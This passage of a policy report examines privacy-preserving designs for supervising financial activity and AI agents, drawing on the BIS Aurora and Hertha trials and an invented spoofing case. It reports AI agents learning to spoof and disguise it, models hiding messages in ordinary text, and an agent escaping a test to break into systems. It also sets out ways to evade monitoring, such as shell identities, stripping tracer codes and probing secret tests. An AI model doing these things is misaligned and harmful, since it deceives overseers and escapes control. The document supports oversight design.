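| None | 0.79 | 93% |
| Gaussian, 0.1 | 0.72 | 92% |
| Laplace, 0.1 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Gaussian, 0.2 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Laplace, 1 | 0.13 | 57% |

Making the attack no better than guessing lowered the score to 0.65, leaving about a quarter of the improvement. Even then, the network can infer an account's flag from the verdict on a new payment if the verdict would be different under a different flag. Adding enough noise to blur those verdicts somewhat cut the score from 0.70 to 0.61, barely above the network's score alone.

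The artificial data probably made the flags look more useful than they are. In the training data, every payment to a flagged account was suspicious. In practice, flagged accounts also receive normal payments, such as wages paid into a new bank account.

### Project Aurora

Money launderers move money through accounts at several banks, so each bank sees only part of a scheme. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested how much it would help banks to pool their data. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies at 29 institutions in six countries. It then added laundering schemes that passed money through layers of accounts or split cash into deposits too small to report.

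BIS first tried to protect all the data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, but the encrypted files were too large. It then encrypted only the details that identify people and had banks add noise to the payment data before sharing it.

| Data available | Method | Launderers found |
|---|---|---|
| One bank's records | Fixed rules | Up to 25% |
| One bank's records | Machine learning | More than twice as many |
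| Each country's protected pool | Machine learning | About 60% |
| Each country's protected pool, with a model trained jointly across borders | Machine learning | About 70% |
| One protected pool for all six countries | Machine learning | About 75% |
| One open pool for all six countries | Machine learning | About 80% |

BIS's headline finding is that banks using protected pooling can find three times as many launderers as a bank working alone (75% compared with 25%), but the lone bank in that comparison also uses older software. A single bank using machine learning found somewhat over 50%, so protected pooling adds perhaps 20 percentage points to that. Open pooling found about five percentage points more than protected pooling.

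BIS also tried leaving all the data at the banks and sharing only adjustments to a common model. This approach found slightly fewer launderers than the 70% design and cut false alarms by 40% compared with one bank's rules. A single bank using machine learning achieved the same cut without sharing anything, and the large pool cut false alarms by 80%. The banks tended to miss links between launderers at different institutions because no one could follow the money from one bank to the next.

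The designs that worked best therefore still stored data centrally, but with names encrypted and payments blurred. BIS warns that someone with the decryption keys, or with enough outside information, might be able to identify the people in the data.

Trials on artificial data do not settle how well software detects real money laundering. BIS knew who every launderer was because it had put them in the data. All the banks used the same format, no fields were missing, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and launderers never changed their methods. The results may partly measure how well software recognises its designers' idea of money laundering. FCA's *Research Note* describes a data set that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority helped to create from real retail banking data, but its laundering scenarios are synthetic too. BIS recommends long, large pilots with real data, run alongside banks'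 existing systems. Even those could not show what share of all laundering a system finds, since nobody has a complete list of real launderers.

### Patterns the software has not seen

*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by BIS and the Bank of England published in 2025, is more informative about unknown patterns. It used 308 million artificial payments among 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. The payment system's operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with pseudonymous identifiers for the sender and receiver. This arrangement is closer to the US audit trail without names than to secure computation.

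BIS planted ten types of laundering scheme and excluded three of them from the training examples. Each system flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

| System | Known schemes | New schemes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment operator alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the operator's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment operator with no past cases to learn from | 8% | 5% | 6% |

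The operator did almost as well as the banks, which knew much more about their customers. Its scores helped the banks with some known schemes that used many accounts at different banks, but on average they were most useful for the three unseen schemes. However, one of these had the same network shape as a known scheme, and each shared at least one warning sign with known schemes, such as large cash deposits or large sums moving between the same people. The test therefore shows that software can recognise variations on old schemes, but leaves open whether it would notice one that nobody had imagined.

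About 1% of the accounts were illicit, so the share of correct alarms can be roughly estimated from the table. With past cases to learn from, about 39 of every 100 accounts the operator flagged were illicit, compared with only six without them. A supervisor with few investigators could flag just the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, of which 95% were illicit, but would then find only about a fifth of the illicit accounts.

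### Choosing what to share

Noise damages some kinds of shared data far more than others. In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) note that when a payment moves between two banks, both record it. Each bank therefore already has part of the history of many accounts at other banks. They tested how much a bank could do with that history alone, again on artificial data.

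Dividing the banks into 32 groups instead of four reduced the share of an outside account's payments that a group could see from 37% to 25%. Yet the detection scores of two leading models fell by only 0.008 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. When banks also shared each account's total incoming and total outgoing payments, their average scores often equalled or slightly exceeded those of a model trained on openly pooled data. This doesn't contradict the rule about open pooling, because a model trained on all the data may not make the best use of them.

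Losavio and colleagues then added noise in smaller, simplified tests. Sharing payment counts raised the detection score by 0.047 without noise, by 0.042 with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, and by only 0.004 at ε = 0.01. In another test, the banks shared the model's detailed internal summary of each account. This raised the score by 0.147 without noise, but lowered it with noise even at an ε of about 195, which gives practically no privacy guarantee.

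A count remains useful after noise is added because one payment changes it by only one. But the privacy guarantee for counts covers only a single payment. Under the group rule, an account with 80 payments would have an ε of up to 8 rather than 0.1, so the noise might not hide that the account was unusually busy.

### Which supervisory tasks the trials tested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns matching known patterns.

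| Task | Evidence from the trials |
|---|---|
| Measure totals | The Estonian prototype added up invoices, but only as a step towards risk scores |
| Match known patterns | Speed in Estonia; detection in the prize, Aurora and Hertha |
| Search for unknown patterns | Hertha's three unseen schemes, which resembled the known ones |
| Identify who is responsible | Not tested; every trial gave each account or company a reliable identifier |
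| Reconstruct an event | Not tested; Aurora compared how much of a laundering network each design revealed, but not what caused what |

Measuring totals is probably the easiest gap to fill. Cybernetica has completed a design and a small prototype of a system that would let European statistical offices calculate joint figures without exchanging their data, but the offices have not yet put it into use. None of the detection trials, including those of 2025 and 2026, ran a live system on real customers' records.

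### What would carry over to AI agents

The Estonian method would transfer best to monitoring AI agents. Like the matched hashes described earlier, it compares two firms' records of the same deal. It needs no past cases, because a mismatch is suspicious in itself. It would not catch pricing agents that kept prices high across rival shops, since the records of all their sales would match.

Machine-learning detection needs confirmed examples of misconduct. Supervisors of agents have few, and nobody knows how typical they are. Tax authorities have the same problem even after decades of audits. In *Value-added tax fraud detection with scalable anomaly detection techniques*, Vanhoeyveld, Martens and Peeters describe the known cases as scarce and unrepresentative, because authorities choose whom to audit. Without examples, Hertha's success rate fell from 39% to 6%. For agents it could be lower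 still, since normal behaviour changes with every new model. Random audits of firms' records would help build a set of confirmed cases of both misconduct and honest behaviour.

The trials also assumed that identities were stable. Each Estonian company has one registry code, yet fraudsters there still set up shadow companies that do no real business. Starting another copy of an agent is much easier than registering a company. If a busy reseller used forty unrelated identifiers, a program could not tell that they belonged to the same reseller, however well it pooled the data.

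An invoice or payment has a few fields that mean the same thing at every bank, but agents' activity records have no common format. A supervisor could have each firm reduce its records to a few standard fields, such as the price, the time and whether a person approved the purchase. The protected program would miss anything those fields left out, including most of the evidence of intent.

Speed may be less of an obstacle than the ten days in Estonia suggest. The prize-winning design was slow to train but checked new payments very quickly. A supervisor could train a model over a weekend and then check agents' purchases as they happened, provided the banks or shops involved kept their side of the system running.

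The tax board's worry about revealing its tests would be more serious with agents. A firm that helped run the protected calculation would know which tests it used, and could have its agents try thousands of variations in a simulation until one passed. A supervisor could keep some tests secret and apply them only to records it had requested, but those tests would not use data from every firm.

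## One case of manipulation by agents under each design, and how the designs combine

The trials on tax and payments each tested one or two designs, so this section uses an invented case to compare the main designs on the same misconduct.

A fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of one company every day for a month. It runs 12 AI agents through accounts at six brokers and instructs them to buy as cheaply as possible. Ten of the agents, two at each of five brokers, each place orders on exchange X to sell 3,000 shares and cancel them within a second. The apparent supply of 30,000 shares pushes the price down from $10.02 to $9.98 on every exchange. Before the price recovers, the other two agents, at the sixth broker, buy 1,000 shares each on exchange Y.

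The agents do this 50 times a day, placing 600 orders: 500 sell orders that they cancel and 100 buy orders. The fund saves $80 each time, or $4,000 a day. Nine other firms have some of the records: the six brokers, the two exchanges and the AI company that hosts the model behind all 12 agents.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes research in simulated markets where a trading program rewarded only for profit learned by itself to manipulate prices by spoofing. Another program learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate trading. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets supervisor AFM, reports that fully autonomous trading by agents is not widespread in real markets and that firms typically still require human-designed approvals.

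### The case under each design

Suppose the central store works like the US audit trail, with a common customer code but no names. The linked records are ready on the sixth day, and a standard test for layering shows one code behind both the cancelled sales and the purchases. A broker then has ten business days to supply the name, so the supervisor could identify the fund a little over three weeks after the first trade. A thief who copied the store would get every customer's orders at every broker, including large investors' half-finished purchases. The store would not contain the agents' instructions or reasoning. Adding them would help the supervisor judge intent but would also give the thief price limits and access tokens.

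Under a purely request-based audit, five brokers each see 100 cancelled orders a day, and the sixth sees 100 unremarkable purchases. Exchange X has the best chance of noticing something, because it receives all 500 sell orders and could see that five brokers' orders are repeatedly placed and cancelled at the same times. It cannot see who profits on exchange Y. If its staff report the pattern, the supervisor can ask the five brokers which customer was behind the orders and get the fund's name within ten business days. Finding the purchases takes another round of requests, which brings the total to about four weeks. If nobody reports anything, the scheme continues. A thief would have to choose a firm to attack, and would get only that firm's records.

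With secure computation, the brokers could run a joint test every night that adds up each customer's quickly cancelled orders across all brokers and checks for purchases on any exchange at the same moments. The fund's code would be revealed within a few days, and its name up to ten business days later. But the test would find nothing if it compared sales and purchases only on the same exchange, or if it ignored customers with fewer than 200 cancellations at any one broker. A thief who broke into a single server would get meaningless shares of the data, unless the firms had used a secure enclave, which holds readable records while it works.

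Noisy statistics would almost certainly miss the fund. Suppose 4,200 agents normally cancel large orders in this company's shares each day, and the fund's ten raise the number to 4,210. With a privacy budget of 0.1 a day and an alarm that goes off by mistake 1% of the time, the chance of an alarm rises to only 2.7%. Averaging 20 days of figures would not help if the normal count varied by 200 from day to day, because the average would still vary by about 45. A thief would learn nothing beyond the published figures, as long as the firms added the noise before anyone collected the true figures.

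| | Central store | Request-based audit | Secure computation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure totals | Exact | Exact but slow, since every broker must reply | Exact | Close estimate |
| Match known patterns | Finds the fund in about a week | Finds it only if exchange X notices | Finds it in days if the test covers both exchanges | Misses it |
| Search for unknown patterns | Possible | Only through random audits | Hardly possible | Only if many agents are involved |
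| Identify who is responsible | Just over three weeks | About four weeks from the first suspicion | Two to three weeks | Never |
| Reconstruct an event | Orders, but no reasoning | Orders and reasoning, if firms kept them intact | No | No |
| What a thief would get | Everyone's orders | One firm's records | Nothing from one server; everything in use from an enclave | Nothing new |

### Combining the designs

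The designs have different weaknesses, so a supervisor could use several of them in layers and pass only a little information from each layer to the next.

| Layer | What it passes on | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy statistics | Daily counts for each share | A standing rule with a fixed yearly privacy budget |
| Joint computation | Customer codes that match a test | An independent panel, which approves each test |
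| Pseudonymous index | The firms that hold records for a code, and the times of activity | A senior official, for one numbered case |
| Sealed records at firms | The requested records and the customer's name | A judge, if the request covers instructions or reasoning |

The joint test has to run every night, not only after the statistics have raised an alarm. Waiting for an alarm would expose fewer people to the test, but it would give the fund a good chance of escaping detection. Even with a perfectly steady normal count, the chance of at least one alarm in 20 trading days would be 42% with the fund's agents and 18% without them. The statistics are more useful for helping the panel find where it needs a new test, for instance when the number of agents cancelling large orders jumps by 500.

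Suppose the joint test covers 200,000 customer codes and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would return the fund's code and those of about 20 innocent customers. An analyst looks up all 21 codes in the index and finds that the fund had agents active at six brokers in the same 50 moments. Most of the other customers traded through only one broker, so the analyst drops 18 codes and seeks records for the remaining three.

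The supervisor immediately orders the firms to preserve those records. The brokers then provide the orders and the fund's name, and the AI company provides the instructions and reasoning. The supervisor checks everything against the commitments the firms lodged on the day. The instructions are harmless, but the reasoning includes a plan to push the price down with orders the agents meant to cancel. This suggests that the agents devised the scheme and that the fund failed to supervise them. The AFM holds that firms remain answerable for what their models do, however complex the technology. If the firms replied within a day, the whole process could take about a week.

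It could also stall at any step. The panel might meet only once a month, or a firm might have deleted its logs. If each of the four layers worked nine times in ten, and a case had to pass through all of them, only 66% of cases would reach the end. For cases that cross borders, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country with strong courts must refuse to identify an agent's principal for a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's legal standards. If the fund's sixth broker were abroad, the supervisor might see the cancelled orders but never obtain the records of the purchases.

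The layers can leak information too. Twenty wrongly flagged customers a night make about 5,000 flags a year, which would become a list of suspects unless the supervisor deleted each flag promptly. They can also undermine one another. If the supervisor published the exact number of codes that the joint test flagged each night, readers could learn things that the noise in the statistics was meant to hide.

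### The new targets

The index contains no prices or messages, but its small size makes it easy to steal. A day's entries for 10 million agent sessions, at 100 bytes each, would total one gigabyte, which a thief could copy in under two minutes over an ordinary office connection. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs of agents' identifiers would show attackers which targets are valuable. Attackers who knew which websites an agent often used could also plant malicious instructions there.

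Replacing the names in the index with codes does not solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised data. Insiders could also misuse the index, because a record of who was active where is a surveillance tool whatever its purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about logging user identifiers for accountability. Deleting entries after a few months and dividing the index between two organisations would both help.

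Stolen keys could do more damage than a stolen index. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which each organisation keeps its own signed log of agents' actions. The signatures make those actions undeniable only if nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key. A thief with a broker's key could sign false records in the broker's name, and a dishonest broker could claim a theft to disown true ones. Commitments lodged before the theft would still be reliable, so firms would need to report a lost key at once.

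The request channel is also a target, because an impostor could use it to trick firms into sending their records. Firms could require two separate signatures on each request, one from the supervisor and one from whoever authorised the case, so that one stolen login would not be enough. They could also copy every request to an independent reviewer, who would notice a sudden increase.

The AI company also remains a target under the layered design, because it holds the instructions and reasoning of all 12 agents and probably those of thousands of other customers' agents. Leaving records with firms does little to spread them out if a few companies host most of the models.

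### Published proposals, and what exists

China has built something close to the index. He et al., several of whom work for the agencies involved, describe a national identity system that links each agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to the services the agent uses.

1. A person proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
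2. The ministry's service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency.
3. The centre links that reference to the public key of each agent the person registers, and issues the agent a credential.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove to a bank or shop that a verified person is behind it. The bank or shop keeps the proof.
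5. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the centre to disclose the reference, then orders the ministry to disclose the name.

For a company such as the fund, the business register does the ministry's job. The ministry holds the names and the centre holds the information about agents, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not match names to agents. A thief who broke into the centre could still see which agents belong together, and would know that one unnamed party ran all 12 of the fund's agents.

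The protection depends on the two agencies staying separate, but both belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can compel both. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs, so no overseer can review a whole trace. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. In July 2026 they said the system was built and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for that quarter. They gave no measurements of its use.

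Registration is voluntary, though services may require it. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), China's standards agency has published separate guidance on identity codes for agents and plans to make the codes mandatory after pilot projects.

Drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a similar arrangement without a state operator. A third-party registry would record each agent's principal and give the agent a different identifier for each counterparty. A neutral party would hold sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm. Because the identifiers differ, a joint test could identify the fund only with the registry's help, as with the escrow service described earlier. Counterparties could choose whether to run checks, so a manipulator could look for brokers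 that skipped them. The proposal builds on existing protocols, but the full system has not been built.

The "regulatory blocks" of Kurshan and colleagues are also only a proposal. The design has a monitor beside each trading model, a module at each firm to combine the monitors' reports, programs at the regulator to compare firms, and independent auditors. A monitor beside one of the fund's agents would see a single order appear and then disappear. Each broker's module would see at most two of the agents, so only the regulator's programs could detect the scheme. But those programs would receive anonymised totals, which would not connect the ten sellers to the two buyers without a common code. *The Agentic Regulator* mentions differential privacy and secure computation as ways to protect firms' data but doesn't work out how to use them.

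Its spoofing example assigns detectors from earlier research to the different layers but doesn't run them together, though their individual results are encouraging. In one simulation, a model that had learned to spoof eventually began trading honestly because a detector kept catching it. A monitor beside the model can also act within milliseconds, which none of the record-based designs can do.

Chan suggests "federated monitoring" in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* It would combine anonymised data on agents from different companies to find signs of large-scale failure. Companies may not build enough of it themselves, because customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on the wider system and rivals are reluctant to share data. US regulators standardised the rules for halting stock trading only after the 1987 crash. Even so, Chan thinks governments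 should mostly watch for gaps at this stage.

AI companies face a smaller version of the problem when they give vetted security teams access to models with strong hacking abilities. The company wants to detect misuse, but the team's prompts may reveal a client's defences. Homomorphic encryption could in principle let the company analyse the prompts without reading them, and secure enclaves could allow the same analysis faster. Login times and request counts reveal less, and the company can monitor them without special tools. Google already uses enclaves to analyse data from phones, but nobody has yet combined all four layers into a working system for supervising agents.

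### Copies, shell companies and changes of identity

The results so far assume that the fund opened all six accounts in its own name. Suppose it registers six shell companies instead, one for each broker. Five customer codes now show cancelled sales and no purchases, and one shows purchases and no cancellations. The standard test finds nothing, whether it is run on a central store or as a joint computation, and the index doesn't link the codes.

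The timing still exposes the fund. A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, so two unrelated customers who each acted in 50 random seconds would act in the same second about 0.1 times a day on average, compared with 50 times for the fund's shells. But finding these matches means comparing every pair of customers. With 200,000 codes there are about 20 billion pairs, which would be manageable in a central store but demanding for secure computation. Honest agents that react to the same news would also act in the same second far more often than they would by chance.

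The AI company might be able to link the shells if the fund ran all 12 agents from one account with the company. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find that account. An authorised body places distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as a reference code in a support message. It then asks the AI company to search a short period of its logs for that text. In the fund's case, each broker could put a different code in an order confirmation. If all the codes turned up under the same account, the shells would have the same operator.

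A careful operator could have software rewrite incoming messages to remove such codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested signals carried by the meaning of the content, which the agent needs to do its job. Their method does not work on models that the operator runs on its own machines. It also assumes that the AI company answers honestly, which is harder to rely on in their main example. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI both ran the agent and held the logs, and the intrusion was traced to OpenAI only when the two firms' separate investigations connected.

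AFM would require every agent that can place or cancel orders to have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it, and an agent's regulatory status would pass to any agent it creates. But the named sponsor may not be the person actually behind the agent. He and colleagues expect a black market in which real people sell their verified identities, as has happened under other real-name systems.

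Copying creates a different problem, because an operator can duplicate an agent, merge two agents, or change one slightly and present it as new. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, find no accepted standard for deciding whether a penalised model is still the same model after 1% of its parameters are altered. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In the Chinese system, agents can share the key of the agent that created them, so a trace can identify the group but not the member that acted.

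This matters less to a market supervisor than it appears, because the supervisor wants to fine or ban the principal. It could organise the index by principal and use individual agents' identifiers only to reconstruct events. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each running copy of an agent separately, but also assigning responsibility to roles in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

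### Coordination without a common principal

Rival shops' pricing agents are harder to supervise than the fund's agents because they actually serve different principals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates agents responsible for keeping records consistent across agents and organisations. That makes sense for a company's internal agents, but the fund's coordinator is the suspect, and the rival shops may not have one. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) instead calls for shared monitoring, because no developer in an open network has everyone's logs.

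Even complete logs might not show whether the shops' agents are colluding. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training may behave alike without coordinating, and suggest replaying an episode under changed conditions to see whether the pattern persists. A supervisor could ask the shops to rerun their agents in a simulation with rivals' prices hidden or delayed. If prices then fell, the agents had probably been responding to one another. The firms would need to have kept the exact version of each agent, which ordinary activity records don't include.

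Idowu and colleagues also propose changing agents' identifiers regularly so that they cannot form stable partnerships. This would also hinder the supervisor, unless a registry linked old identifiers to new ones. They also suggest adapting the leniency programmes that competition authorities offer companies, so that the first agent to report collusion receives lighter treatment. Such reports require no pooled data, but an agent might file false ones against a competitor, or might not recognise its own behaviour as collusion.

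### Records in free text

The joint test works on orders because each order has a price, a quantity and a time. But the fund's plan is in the agents' reasoning, where one agent may write "cancel before it fills" and another "keep the offer up just long enough". A fixed search for the word "cancel" would miss the second phrase and flag many honest traders.

Firms could have a language model label each record with answers to standard questions, such as whether the agent intended to cancel an order when it placed it. They could then enter the labels into a joint computation without the text. But labelling every record would produce too many false alarms, even if the labels were accurate. Suppose 100 records in a million show such an intention and the labels are right 95% of the time. The model would find 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 50,000 others. It would do much better on the few hundred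 orders from customers that a test on prices and times had already flagged, so the supervisor should examine the text last. This would also keep most people's messages private.

Labelling can also fail because an agent could write misleading reasoning, and Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. A human reading the full record might miss those too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* avoids exposing sensitive text by storing only a hash of what the agent sent to each tool. An exchange could check the hash of an order against its own copy, but no other firm has a copy of the agent's reasoning, so the agent's firm has to keep the original reasoning.

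### A small, short-lived central store

The layered design is still weak at finding unknown patterns. Each joint test is written to detect misconduct that somebody has already imagined, and random audits cover only a small sample. A supervisor could fill part of this gap with a central store limited to the riskiest activity. The store might hold all agents' orders in markets that can collapse within minutes. It would include customer codes but no names or reasoning, and the supervisor would delete everything after seven days. Analysts could look for new patterns, compare all 20 billion pairs of customers and reconstruct a crash the next morning without waiting for hundreds of replies. A thief who copied the store once would get seven days of records, compared with three years from a store that kept them as long as the US audit trail can.

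However, short storage protects people's trading histories much better than their current plans, and the last seven days of records are the most valuable to many thieves. A fund's orders from two years ago are of little use to a rival, but this week's orders show what the fund is still buying. An intruder who stayed undetected for six months could also copy each week's records before they are deleted.

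Deleting records after seven days also destroys evidence. OpenAI's agent intruded into the Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days later. A seven-day store would have deleted the relevant records almost seven weeks before that date. The supervisor could freeze records linked to a suspected offence, but only if it suspected something within the week. For everything else it would depend on the firms' sealed copies, so the store could supplement those copies but not replace them.

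If only the largest traders counted as high risk, the store would leave out the invented fund, whose 600 orders a day are a tiny share of the market. Storing every agent's orders in a few fragile markets would cover the fund if it traded there. Supervisors would then face pressure to add markets and keep the data longer, particularly after a scandal that the stored data had not revealed. The law that created the store should therefore limit which markets it covers and how long it keeps data, and give the store an expiry date.

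On those terms, the store seems worth having where a sudden collapse could hurt many people and no audit trail exists. It is much harder to justify for shopping and negotiation, where a delay of a week or two does less harm and the records reveal more about people's lives. Analysts should work inside the store without downloading extracts, since copies elsewhere would outlast the seven days.
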